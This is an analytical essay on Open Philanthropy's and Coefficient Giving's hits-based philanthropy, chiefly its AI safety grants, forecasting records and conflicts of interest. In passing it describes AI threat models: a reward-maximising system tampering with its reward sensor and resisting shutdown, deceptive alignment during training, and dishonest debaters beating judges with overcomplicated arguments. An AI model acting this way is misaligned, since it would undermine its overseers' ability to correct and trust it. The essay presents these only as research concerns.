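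Sempere built a rough model of what national reform might achieve. He assumed that $2 billion to $20 billion would buy a 1% to 10% chance of cutting the number of prisoners by 25% to 75%, and that success would bring the change forward by 5 to 50 years. He valued each year of imprisonment averted at between 0.2 and 6 quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, a measure that normally counts a year in full health as 1. The model gave a cost of about $8,160 per QALY, compared with his figure of $245 for the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. Both numbers include a correction he made after commenters pointed out that he had averaged the ratios misleadingly.

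That makes bed nets 33 times as cost-effective, while the scores of 250 and 1,000 imply a ratio of only four. Sempere's inputs are personal guesses, and his main model is of a transformation that would cost 10 to 100 times what Open Philanthropy spent. It also leaves out the public money saved by holding fewer prisoners and any crimes that released prisoners would commit. For one of the most promising targets, closing the Rikers Island jail in New York, he estimated $837 per QALY, close to the $690 he calculated for cash transfers. A defender of the programme could add that its early grants were meant to build a movement, which might achieve reforms at lower cost later.

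Open Philanthropy staff, who read the review before Sempere published it, told him that three of his suggested explanations sounded most accurate: early calculations had made the cause look competitive, a limited investment would show whether it deserved more, and the work offered influence over the attention and money others were already giving the issue. Sempere remained unsure whether the donors' politics had also played a part.

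A hits-based funder should expect some whole programmes to disappoint, so the criticism of the timing is more serious. Sempere counts two rounds of what look like parting grants, about $50 million in 2019 and another $50 million in 2021. He accepts that charities can suffer badly when a funder leaves abruptly, but generous exits make experiments more expensive. In Kerr and colleagues' example, nine tests in ten fail. If every failure also cost the funder $50 in parting grants that did no good, those grants would add an average of $45 to the cost of each test, and the most the funder should pay for the test itself would fall from $89 to $44.

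### The middle of the risk range

Berger once expected the best grants to be either very safe or very risky, partly because of feedback. Safe grants would give staff quick feedback, helping them learn and correct their mistakes. The riskiest grants, especially those aimed at global catastrophic risks such as those from AI, would lack that feedback, but their enormous possible benefits would make up for it. Grants in the middle seemed to carry some risk and provide poor feedback, with too little upside.

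He came to believe that they can match some of the best direct health charities because of other funders' long record in global health research and Open Philanthropy's own results in policy fields such as housing. DIV's portfolio supports his view, since more than a fifth of its innovations reached a million people.

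## Work on AI risk as a long shot

Work on AI risk is at the riskiest end of that range. In his December 2016 essay on worldview diversification, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy was more likely than not to have no impact at all in this cause. He had still made it a priority that year because the stakes seemed so high and so few others were funding it.

### The case in 2016

Karnofsky's argument concerned transformative AI, his term for AI that brings about a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. Without this belief, he would probably still have funded the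 cause, but with less urgency.

He admitted that the evidence was poor. In the survey of AI researchers he found most useful, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that by 2024 AI could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. He suspected that many respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three friends who worked in machine learning. They and three other young researchers listed the important kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. Nothing on the list clearly required decades of trial and error or a long series of breakthroughs. The conversations were private, so outsiders could not check any of this.

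Karnofsky had earlier criticised donors who multiplied vast stakes by arbitrary tiny probabilities. He argued that his 10% chance of transformative AI was different because it came from an investigation that could have produced a lower number. He also thought it was high enough to distinguish from other long shots, such as meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, to which he gave a chance of 5% or less. But this argument covers only the arrival of transformative AI. Karnofsky gave no figure for the chance of a catastrophe, and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, since people would try to prevent it.

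In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky worried mainly about accidents and about misuse by people such as terrorists or authoritarian rulers. His example of an accident involves a system that learns to maximise a numerical reward, as a game-playing program learns to maximise its score. A capable enough system might discover that it could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then stop people from switching the system off or repairing it. It might discover this strategy only once it was powerful and in use in the real world, so it could pass every earlier test.

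Two of the small groups working on such problems, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, each had an annual budget of about $1 million, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). The only large private donor Karnofsky knew of was Elon Musk, who had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a new non-profit.

Karnofsky's biggest reservation was that useful work might not be possible so early. Transformative AI could be more than a century away, and research on the systems of 2016 might have no bearing on it. He answered that a funder could at least help the field grow, so that more people with technical training would understand the problem when it became pressing. Open Philanthropy recommended about $11 million in AI grants that year, half of it to start a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.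 Karnofsky's review of the year, *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, could not yet point to any tangible impact.

### The premises in 2026

Just over half of Karnofsky's 20 years have passed. No economic upheaval on the scale of the industrial revolution has happened yet, but AI has advanced much faster than Berger expected. He wrote in Coefficient Giving's March 2026 annual letter that people who expected human-level AI soon had made far more accurate predictions than he had. He had begun each of the past few years half expecting progress to slow, but now saw continued fast progress as the default. One of his reasons was that METR, an organisation that measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, was running out of tasks hard enough for the newest models. He added that extrapolating a trend this way can also inflate a bubble.

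If the chance of transformative AI by 2036 is 50% instead of 10%, and nothing else changes, work on its risks is worth five times as much. But if transformative AI arrives sooner, the work has less time to have an effect. Karnofsky favoured building a field partly because he thought philanthropists could be patient. A programme that needs ten years to produce senior researchers does little good if the danger arrives in three. Coefficient Giving now has a team planning for that possibility. Even if progress is fast, it remains uncertain how likely powerful AI is to cause a catastrophe.

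Karnofsky's point about the lack of other funders holds up less well today. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes a field with plenty of capital and very few people able to find good uses for it. A new member of its AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. But many kinds of work still have nobody doing them. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* mentions policy work in important but neglected countries and better security for AI developers. *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for founders, has the same aim. These are recruitment notices, so Coefficient Giving had an interest in stressing how much remained to be done. If they are right, extra money now achieves little until someone creates a project that can use it.

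### The factors in the estimate

The expected benefit of a grant for AI safety depends on how much it lowers the risk of a catastrophe. One way to break this down is:

reduction in risk = chance of catastrophe without safety work × chance that safety work prevents it × the grant's share of that effect

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, safety work as a whole has a 10% chance of preventing it, and one grant contributes a thousandth of that effect. The grant then lowers the risk by 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. These numbers are only illustrative, and small errors in them compound, so if each is three times too high, the result is 27 times too high.

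The best evidence about the chance of catastrophe concerns timing, while the evidence that very powerful systems would behave badly is more indirect. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In about 2022, a DeepMind team trained a model to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving sees this as a warning that good behaviour may not carry over when AI moves from human-level tasks to superhuman ones. Optimists expect more capable models to generalise better, but both sides are extrapolating from systems weaker than the ones they are arguing about.

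The chance that safety work would prevent a catastrophe has the least evidence behind it. Safety research can change how companies build AI. Irving helped early on to establish reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, and companies now use it widely. But nobody has shown that RLHF or any other method would control a system far more capable than its makers. Irving thinks the companies' current mix of methods could work, but knows of no strong argument that it will. The effect of policy is no easier to estimate, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that a law averted.

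A grant's contribution is easier to study. A funder can count the researchers the grant trained or the organisations they founded, and ask what those researchers would have done without it. This evidence can show that a grant helped the field grow, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the other two factors.

### Bets that fail together

If 20 grants each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

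AI grants may not be independent. Suppose none of the 20 can succeed unless AI companies are willing to adopt safety methods developed by outsiders, and there is a 20% chance that they are. If the companies are willing, each grant has a 50% chance of success. Each grant still has a 10% chance overall (0.2 × 0.5), but the chance of at least one hit is now only about 20%, because every grant fails if the companies are unwilling.

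Both sets of grants have an expected two hits, so they are equally valuable if every hit adds the same amount of good, which is doubtful for AI safety. If one reliable method is enough to prevent a catastrophe, a second adds little and a tenth almost nothing, so the independent grants are worth more than four times as much as the linked ones.

Karnofsky recognised a version of this problem in the worldview essay. He thought a funder backing ten very different causes could reasonably hope for a hit, but he expected only a limited benefit because the bets were few and Open Philanthropy applied similar reasoning to all of them. Grants within a single cause are likely to have even more in common.

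Funding work that relies on different assumptions raises the chance of at least one hit. If the 20 grants fall into four groups of five, and each group depends on a separate premise with a 20% chance of being true, that chance rises to 58%. Coefficient Giving's stated policy follows this logic. In his letter, Berger describes its AI giving as diversified, with no single theory of change (an account of how the work is supposed to lead to a good outcome), and says it prefers projects that would be useful in many possible futures. Karnofsky had expressed the same preference in 2016.

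Technical research and policy work can fail for different reasons, since research needs companies to use its results and policy work needs governments to act. But both assume that advanced AI is dangerous and that people can do something about it in time. Both also depend on the funder's judgement, so a mistake there could affect every AI grant at once. In 2016 Karnofsky worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruism movement formed an echo chamber that made the cause seem more important than it was.

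### Grants that do harm

A failed grant can also do harm, and Karnofsky thought even a well-meaning funder could easily do harm in AI. Publicity about AI risk could lead to exaggerated news coverage and then to premature regulation, which might turn AI researchers against the subject. Funding research that leading scientists considered misguided could also discredit safety work.

Safety work may also speed up AI development. RLHF, which made language models easier to steer, also helped turn them into popular products such as ChatGPT. People who train in safety sometimes go on to build more capable systems. A grant can also make a risky project look more responsible than it is, which is one objection to Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI.

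These harms can matter even when each is much smaller than a hit. If a grant has a 10% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by one in 10,000, and a 30% chance of raising it by a fifth of that amount, the expected harm cancels 60% of the expected benefit.

Karnofsky responded by seeking more advice. He wanted technical experts to help choose grants, and his team spoke to 25 AI researchers, making a particular effort to find sceptics. Most seemed broadly supportive, although a few prominent researchers the team expected to be highly sceptical declined to talk. He also argued that AI risk had already attracted enough attention to make premature regulation possible, so careful analysis was more likely than silence to improve the debate.

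Those who defend safety grants against the charge that they speed up AI can point out that far fewer people work on safety than on making AI more capable. If 100 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities, a new safety researcher enlarges the first group by 1%. If she later moves to capabilities work, she enlarges the second by only 0.01%. This is a fair reply about most individual careers, but it works less well for ideas, because a single method can change what the whole industry builds, as RLHF did.

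### The Stanford grant and MATS

Berger's main example of a successful early AI bet is MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. He writes that Open Philanthropy made its first grant of $250,000 in 2019, when what became MATS was a side project of some Stanford students. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each.

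The original grant looks less like a bet on AI. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* describes a $250,000 grant from December 2019, which matches Berger's amount and date. It funded student research and a speaker series organised by two lecturers who taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction", and the description does not mention AI or a training programme. The students Berger refers to belonged to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which launched in May 2020, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* lists a further $1.5 million for the group in January 2021, and the first MATS cohort began the following winter.

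Open Philanthropy seems to have backed people interested in catastrophic risks, some of whom later had an idea that worked. This fits Karnofsky's advice to support good people with few conditions. It also means nobody could have estimated the chance of this particular hit when approving the grant.

By 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows, and it reported that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. In its 2024 survey of earlier cohorts, 78% of the 72 respondents were doing alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Only 46% of the alumni replied, so the share would be 36% if none of the others were doing such research. MATS treats the results of a later survey as an upper bound on the programme's impact, because successful alumni are more likely to respond.

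Some fellows would have entered the field anyway. But one respondent to the 2024 survey said that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, would not exist without MATS. Another, a co-founder of the research group Timaeus, thought that someone would probably have developed a similar agenda, but more than a year later. The survey also gives some evidence of possible harm. MATS found three alumni who described their work as building AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires much of its general ability, and one of those two also worked on alignment.

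Berger, who discloses that his wife works at MATS, can reasonably call the programme a success at training people. The first $250,000 accounts for only part of that success, since Open Philanthropy and other donors later gave much more. How much the alumni's work has reduced the risk from AI is unknown.

### $160 million for Resolution

That small grant is connected, through Timaeus, to one of Coefficient Giving's largest AI bets. In 2026 Timaeus researchers joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to found Resolution, a non-profit first called Sequent, with Irving as chief scientist. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant consists of $108 million plus $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed it six weeks after the first conversation and is the only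 funder for now. The grant is 640 times the size of the 2019 one. It is slightly larger than the $157 million that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave across more than 200 grants in 2025, though Resolution will presumably spend it over several years.

Resolution wants theories and experiments that give people good reason to trust a superintelligent system before anyone builds it. One line of research is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that honesty will be the winning strategy. Irving told 80,000 Hours about an experiment at OpenAI in which people took the debaters' roles and argued about physics problems. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the flaw in it. Researchers still have no good solution. Resolution hopes to find methods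 that overcome such obstacles, or to prove where existing methods fail.

Resolution's founders say that all of their research bets could fail, and that they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. They plan to give several research directors considerable freedom, so the grant is itself a small portfolio. But Resolution expects most of its impact to come from using AI to automate much of the research, and the founders are not confident that this will work in time. If it doesn't, several of the bets may fail together. The founders hope, however, that partial success in one area will fill a gap in another.

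Making $52 million conditional gives Coefficient Giving some protection, but hiring well and needing more computing power would show only that Resolution can grow, not that its methods work. Growth could also hurt other groups in the field, and the founders acknowledge that they may draw experienced researchers away from them. The founders plan to review findings for possible misuse before publishing them.

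Resolution could also be useful without solving the problem. If its researchers find only obstacles, they intend to warn people that alignment is harder than the companies assume, which is easier to do from outside those companies. Irving already thinks AI development should slow down, and guesses that agreement among fewer than ten people could make that happen. A warning would reduce the risk only if it changed what those people, or the governments above them, decided.

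## How anyone could tell that the AI bet was failing

A funder that expects nine grants in ten to achieve nothing can explain every failure as the likely result and treat every success as evidence that hits-based giving works. The obvious objection is that nothing could ever show such a funder to be wrong.

The charge is mistaken for many kinds of grant. If each grant has an independent 10% chance of success, 20 failures in a row have a probability of about 12%, which is unlucky but unremarkable. The probability of 44 in a row is about 1%. If the chance of success were only 1%, the probability of those 44 failures would be 64%, or 66 times as high. Someone who had thought the 10% figure ten times as plausible as the 1% figure should then favour 1% by more than six to one. A large funder makes enough grants to run this test. Open Philanthropy made 311 in 2019, according to its review, *Our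 Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, which Gertler (2020) reposted on the EA Forum.

The arithmetic works only if the grants' outcomes are independent and someone can tell which grants succeeded. Grants on AI risk meet neither condition. If they all depend on one premise and that premise is false, 4,400 failures in a row are no more surprising than 44.

No one can observe a catastrophe that the work prevented, either. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10% without safety work, and the work lowers it to 9%, which would be an enormous success. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is then 91% if the work succeeded and 90% if it did nothing, so a century without one would be almost no evidence of whether the work succeeded. A catastrophe would be only slightly better evidence, and there might be no survivors to learn from it.

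### Hoffman's objection

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, in a deal that put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. Shortly afterwards, Benjamin Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, argued in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* (2017) that the funder was using trust it had earned for one kind of work to fund another. He compared this to a business that keeps borrowing against its earlier promises.

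In Hoffman's account, GiveWell built its reputation on charities backed by randomised trials, but measured its own impact by how much money donors gave on its advice. It then moved into speculative causes, where donors had to rely more on its staff's judgement. Buying a seat on OpenAI's board relied on that judgement even more, because it assumed that Karnofsky could improve on the decisions of the people running it. Hoffman knew of nobody who had checked how much good GiveWell's early recommendations had done.

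One of Hoffman's examples was VillageReach, a charity that worked on vaccine logistics in Mozambique. GiveWell had estimated that the charity could save a life for $1,000, which led donors to give it over $2 million. GiveWell later found reasons to doubt that estimate, but it told Hoffman that it had not prioritized studying the long-run results. It had also decided not to track malaria rates in places where the Against Malaria Foundation handed out nets, because the data were too unreliable.

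In the EA Forum discussion of *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, one reader defended the decision about malaria data. The reader argued that malaria rates rise and fall for many reasons, which is why researchers ran randomised trials of nets, and that a rise in rates after a distribution would not have shown that nets don't work. Hoffman replied that an effect large enough to show up in trials should usually be visible after a mass distribution too. The reader's argument about nets is more convincing, but only because the trials exist. Nobody can run a comparable trial of AI safety research, because it would need many worlds, some with the research and some without.

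Another reader thought GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had earned their credibility by publishing their reasoning. Donors could judge the quality of the analysis and decide, without waiting for outcomes, that these organizations would choose better than they could. The same reader admitted that a community which trusts whatever seems sensible to it is vulnerable to groupthink, and wanted more retrospective studies. The argument is partly convincing for AI, because Karnofsky had published a long case for the cause in 2016, but much of that case rested on private conversations.

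A commenter on Hoffman's site pointed out that Good Ventures was supplying the money and could question the staff directly. The commenter estimated that Good Ventures could evaluate most grants within about two years, when it would probably have spent less than a tenth of what it meant to give. This is a good answer about the funder as a whole but a weaker one about AI. In two years, a donor can learn whether a research group has hired people and published papers, but not whether it has made a catastrophe less likely.

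### Forecasts by staff

Open Philanthropy has recorded numerical predictions about its grants since early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Staff write down the probability of an event, such as a grantee opening offices in two more countries, and later mark the prediction true or false. Luke Muehlhauser explained in an internal document that Open Philanthropy might never know whether its grant had caused a success, but it could at least check whether its predictions had come true.

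*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022, of which 1,345 had come due and 743 had been judged true or false. Prieto found that staff were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events they called 60% likely happened roughly 60% of the time. The main exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence, but there were only eight of these, and slightly more than half came true.

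Calibration alone is a low standard, because a forecaster can achieve it by answering 50% to every question if half the events happen. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, is more demanding. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, scored 0.21, though on different questions. Open Philanthropy's staff were roughly calibrated but not much good at telling which events would happen. They typically spent seconds or minutes on a forecast.

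The figures may also overstate the forecasters' accuracy. The same person usually chose the question, made the forecast and scored it, and 602 of the predictions that had come due had not been scored. When Prieto posted the analysis on the EA Forum as *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, a reader noticed that the small errors at both ends of the scale suggested overconfidence. Prieto ran further checks and agreed there was some evidence of it.

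A bigger problem is that forecasts can come true even if the grants don't reduce the risk from AI. Staff can be right that a group will hire three researchers and still be wrong that hiring them reduces that risk. One of Prieto's examples is an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy will want to renew a grant, which mostly tests whether the funder can predict its own decisions. Another is a 75% chance that a trusted expert will think highly of the grantee's work. If the expert shares the funder's assumptions, that forecast can come true even when the assumptions are wrong.

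A Brier score of 0.25 or worse would have been a bad result. About a quarter of Open Philanthropy's focus areas had one, though Prieto does not name them. He advised overconfident staff to make less extreme predictions. He was unsure how forecasts affected grant decisions, but thought decision-makers treated them as one piece of evidence among others. A poor score for the AI team would probably have changed how it made forecasts but not its budget. Keeping the budget unchanged would have been defensible, since even an excellent score would not have shown that the grants were reducing risk.

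GiveWell has had trouble with forecasts even where it can measure results. It reviewed 660 forecasts it had made between 2021 and 2023 and had outcomes for 198. In one forecast that lacked an outcome, staff had given a 60% chance that by April 2023 they would rate a water-treatment programme at least six to eight times as cost-effective as cash. The date passed before they had enough new data to update their estimate (GiveWell, 2024). They can still settle that question later, but it may never be possible to settle the main claim behind an AI grant.

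Forecasts can also test the premise that AI is advancing quickly. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of 111 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had resolved by June 2023. Short-range questions like these are more useful than Karnofsky's 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, because if none has arrived by then, the outcome he thought 90% likely will have occurred. A long stall in AI progress would have been a good reason to spend less, or at least more slowly. AI instead advanced quickly, which shows that the problem may be urgent but not that the grants are helping.

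Coefficient Giving closed its fund for outside forecasting work in March 2026, though it still pays for some through its other funds. Its grantmakers continue to make predictions about their own grants.

### Careers and adopted research

Intermediate results come closer to the purpose of a grant. A training programme should produce people who work on AI safety, and surveys of MATS alumni suggest that MATS does. If most alumni had left the field, or had said they would have entered it without MATS, Coefficient Giving would have had a strong reason to stop funding MATS, but a weaker reason to spend less on AI risk, because it could have moved the money to another training programme.

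Open Philanthropy's earlier AI Fellowship, which gave scholarships to promising AI researchers, did attract this sort of criticism. Ryan Carey, who worked on AI risk, complained in a comment on Gertler's post that it seemed to choose fellows for their publications, supervisors and universities, and put very little weight on whether their work was relevant to safety. He had come across only a few papers by the fellows selected between 2018 and 2020. He suspected that excellent researchers in unrelated areas would take the money without changing what they worked on.

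Someone involved in the fellowship replied that it was meant to build a community slowly, over several years. That may have been right, but people can excuse any early disappointment if they don't say when they expect the benefit. Four months later Carey noted that Open Philanthropy had introduced funding for early-career people who wanted to improve the long-term future. He expected this to make its AI scholarships as a whole more relevant. If the fellowship failed, the likely remedy was a different kind of AI grant.

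Another possible measure is whether AI companies adopt the research. It would have been a bad sign if, after a decade of grants, no company used any method that safety researchers had helped develop. Companies widely use one such method, RLHF, but people who think it sped up dangerous development can cite its adoption as evidence of harm.

Open Philanthropy also tried to evaluate its impact more directly. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky reported "hints of impact" in criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, where its giving was most mature and aimed at near-term results, but he made no such claim for AI. He planned a team that would independently check programme staff's reviews of their own work. By May 2020 it had finished one major case study and started several smaller ones, all about grants that had plausibly had a significant impact. Open Philanthropy kept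 them private because they drew on frank conversations with grantees. Studies of apparent successes can show whether the funder deserves credit for them, but not how many other grants achieved nothing.

Open Philanthropy left criminal justice reform, one of the two causes with visible results, after the programme scored well below its bar for new programmes. AI grants have no comparable score, so they cannot fall below such a bar. A cause can therefore be safer from cuts because nobody can measure its results, which is a perverse incentive for a funder that wants to learn from its mistakes.

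### Paying critics

Even if outcomes can't test the bet, critics can test the argument for it. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. Entrants could address how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was to arrive by 2043, or how likely humans were to lose control of AGI and suffer an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. Open Philanthropy defined AGI as AI able to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, including some from the global health side. Their estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second.

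Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023) named the six winners in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* and described them as more sceptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy. One argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Another estimated a default chance below 1% of deceptive alignment, in which a system hides its real aims during training. Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risks, which it considered the best recent challenge to its views.

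When asked how much the judges had changed their minds, Schukraft said he wouldn't interpret the winning essays as having moved their views "a ton". The essays may have been unconvincing, and several commenters thought the one about markets was weak. But the judges were also evaluating challenges to their own organisation's beliefs. When a reader raised the risk of groupthink in the comments on Open Philanthropy's announcement, Schukraft shared the worry and said the organisation had considered using outside judges. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that, because the judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays, readers could not tell which arguments had persuaded the judges and which the judges had merely found clear.

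A judge lowering their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 5% would have been a serious defeat for Open Philanthropy. Other things equal, that change makes preventing the catastrophe worth a tenth as much. Even then, Open Philanthropy probably would not have cut the budget. At least one judge was already at about 5%, which many people would still consider an alarming chance of an existential catastrophe, and the announcement did not tie any change of view to a change in spending. Open Philanthropy could have made the contest a stronger test by committing beforehand, for instance, to cut the next year's AI grants by a quarter if the judges' median estimate halved.

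### Other causes as a check

Karnofsky thought that backing ten very different causes would also help a hits-based funder judge its own work. If Open Philanthropy put everything into one long shot such as AI risk, it might make excellent grants and never have a success, or get lucky and look far more reliable than it was. If it backed ten causes and had no hits at all, that would be some evidence that it was doing something wrong.

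How much can be learned from ten misses depends on each cause's chance of producing a hit. If that chance is 30%, ten independent misses have a probability of about 3%, and the funder should be worried. If it is 10%, the probability is 35%, and ten misses reveal little. A 30% chance is plausible for causes that each receive dozens of grants over many years. If the causes rest on shared reasoning, the misses are not independent and provide weaker evidence.

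This mainly tests the funder's general judgement. Successes in housing and farm animal welfare suggest that the organisation can find neglected problems and capable people, and both skills are useful in AI. They don't show that advanced AI is dangerous or that safety research can help, and treating them as if they did would repeat the step that Hoffman criticised. Donors would learn more from failure in every other cause. The same leaders and methods are behind the AI grants, so donors would have good reason to trust those grants less, even if nobody could identify one that had failed.

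## To whom a hits-based funder answers

If results cannot show whether a grant is working, people who doubt it need another way to object. Critics of large foundations mainly complain that very few people make the decisions, that those people are often close to the ones they fund, and that the affected public has no say. Addressing one complaint may not address another. For example, publishing every friendship between Coefficient Giving's staff and its grantees would inform the public without giving it a vote.

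### Few decision-makers

Customers can put a bad company out of business, and voters can remove a politician whose spending they dislike. The political philosopher Rob Reich points out in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that nobody can do either to a foundation. Foundations also hear little honest criticism, because most of the people who deal with them want their money.

At Coefficient Giving, one couple supplies about 80% of the money. Tuna regards a donor's independence as an advantage, although she told Stanford PACS that it means constantly making decisions "you can't fully defend yet". For most of her time in philanthropy, she cared mainly about global health. She came to see AI safety as urgent by watching the technology improve and trusting the colleagues who knew the subject best. That division of work is sensible, but it means that the donors, who are best placed to overrule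 the staff on AI, rely on the staff's advice to decide whether to do so.

Hits-based giving also makes it harder for a funder to hold its grantees accountable. Open Philanthropy first assumed it would review each grant's performance in depth and publish the results. As its early grants ended, it concluded that a focus on grantees' "accountability" had limited benefits for a hits-based funder, according to Davis (2018). Nobody can fairly blame a grantee for the failure of a project that was always likely to fail. The public therefore can't count on the funder to discipline the groups it pays.

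*Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to Reich in Boston Review, objects that this view of accountability is too formal. American federal judges don't face voters either, but the Supreme Court still tends to follow public opinion. Informal pressure affects Coefficient Giving too. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) worried that a bad reputation would make Open Philanthropy less attractive to employees, grantees and partners. He also wrote that it received little helpful criticism from the general public and relied mostly on the people who knew its causes best. In AI safety, many of those people work for groups it funds or may want to apply for a grant, so they have a reason to soften their criticism.

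### Ties to grantees

In his 2016 essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would not put "extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest". He conceded that such conflicts would be a major problem for a funder looking for the grants with the strongest evidence, but he thought a hits-based funder would lose too much without its friends' ideas.

He did propose safeguards. Staff should tell decision-makers about their ties, look for opposing views, ask how their friendships might be distorting their judgement, and consult colleagues without such ties. Senior staff should also understand the most important issues themselves where they could. Even then, some grants would appeal strongly to his friends and to hardly anyone else, and he thought turning those down would sacrifice too much.

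Favouritism is hardest to detect where evidence is weakest. If a grantmaker overrates a friend's malaria charity, trials and coverage surveys may expose the mistake. But suppose ten AI research groups are equally good, and a grantmaker rates the two run by friends a fifth too highly. A funder with money for two groups will pick the friends' groups every time, and later results may never reveal the error.

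Karnofsky also considered an unusually strict rule, under which he would ask his friends not to advise him or apply for money. That would indeed have lost some good ideas. A milder rule would let the friends apply but have somebody else judge the application. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* now provides for this. Staff who investigate grants keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, mentors, former employers and financial interests that overlap with their work, and update it at least once a year. The legal team can then recommend disclosing a conflict to the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the grant. Its choice depends partly on whether a suitable reviewer is available, and one may be hard to find in a field as small as AI safety.

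Outsiders see very little of this. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy largely stopped disclosing its staff's relationships with grantees and removed most earlier disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives privacy as one reason. This is fair to the individuals, but the funder could protect their privacy and still publish how many of its AI grants involved a close tie and how often it brought in an independent reviewer.

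### The OpenAI grant

One disclosure that remained public concerns the $30 million grant to OpenAI. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. As a member of OpenAI's board, he would oversee its safety and governance work with one other member.

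Open Philanthropy mostly wanted influence. It thought OpenAI might become extraordinarily important if transformative AI came early, and it expected to do more good as a close partner than as a funder. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two leading organisations of the kind it wanted to work with, largely because of its technical advisers' views. Two of those advisers worked at OpenAI, which shows how hard it can be to separate expertise from interest. Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI labs and safety groups. But the person with the closest ties to OpenAI ran Open Philanthropy, so any staff member who objected would have been objecting to their boss. The best internal check was probably Tuna, who still had to approve grants in 2016.

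Open Philanthropy handled disclosure well, since any reader could learn about the housemates and the engagement, but it explained the grant less well. It wrote that communicating its full thinking about the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult". It planned to review the grant informally each year and to ask, among other questions, whether the partnership had led to concrete changes at OpenAI.

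Readers of the EA Forum later asked about Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a commenter who had reread messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky said Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The commenter added that a board member's influence is hard to prove and that there might be legal limits on what anyone could share. *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* quotes an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in which Karnofsky said the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early time.

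The commenters also disagreed about whether the money had sped OpenAI up. One thought that without it, OpenAI would probably just have raised its next round of funding sooner. Another compared AI research to paying $1 million per draw to take balls from an urn in which 1% are winners. An extra $30 million would give a lab with no other money a 26% chance of at least one winner, but would add only about one percentage point to the chances of a lab that could already afford 300 draws. OpenAI's founding donors had pledged up to $1 billion, so it may have been closer to the second case, if the pledged money was really available to it.

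Outsiders can't settle either dispute, because the best evidence is in private messages and the memories of those involved. Coefficient Giving now generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, since a board member owes loyalty to the grantee, and suggests that they attend board meetings as observers instead. This policy would make a similar arrangement less likely.

### Reich's defence of foundations

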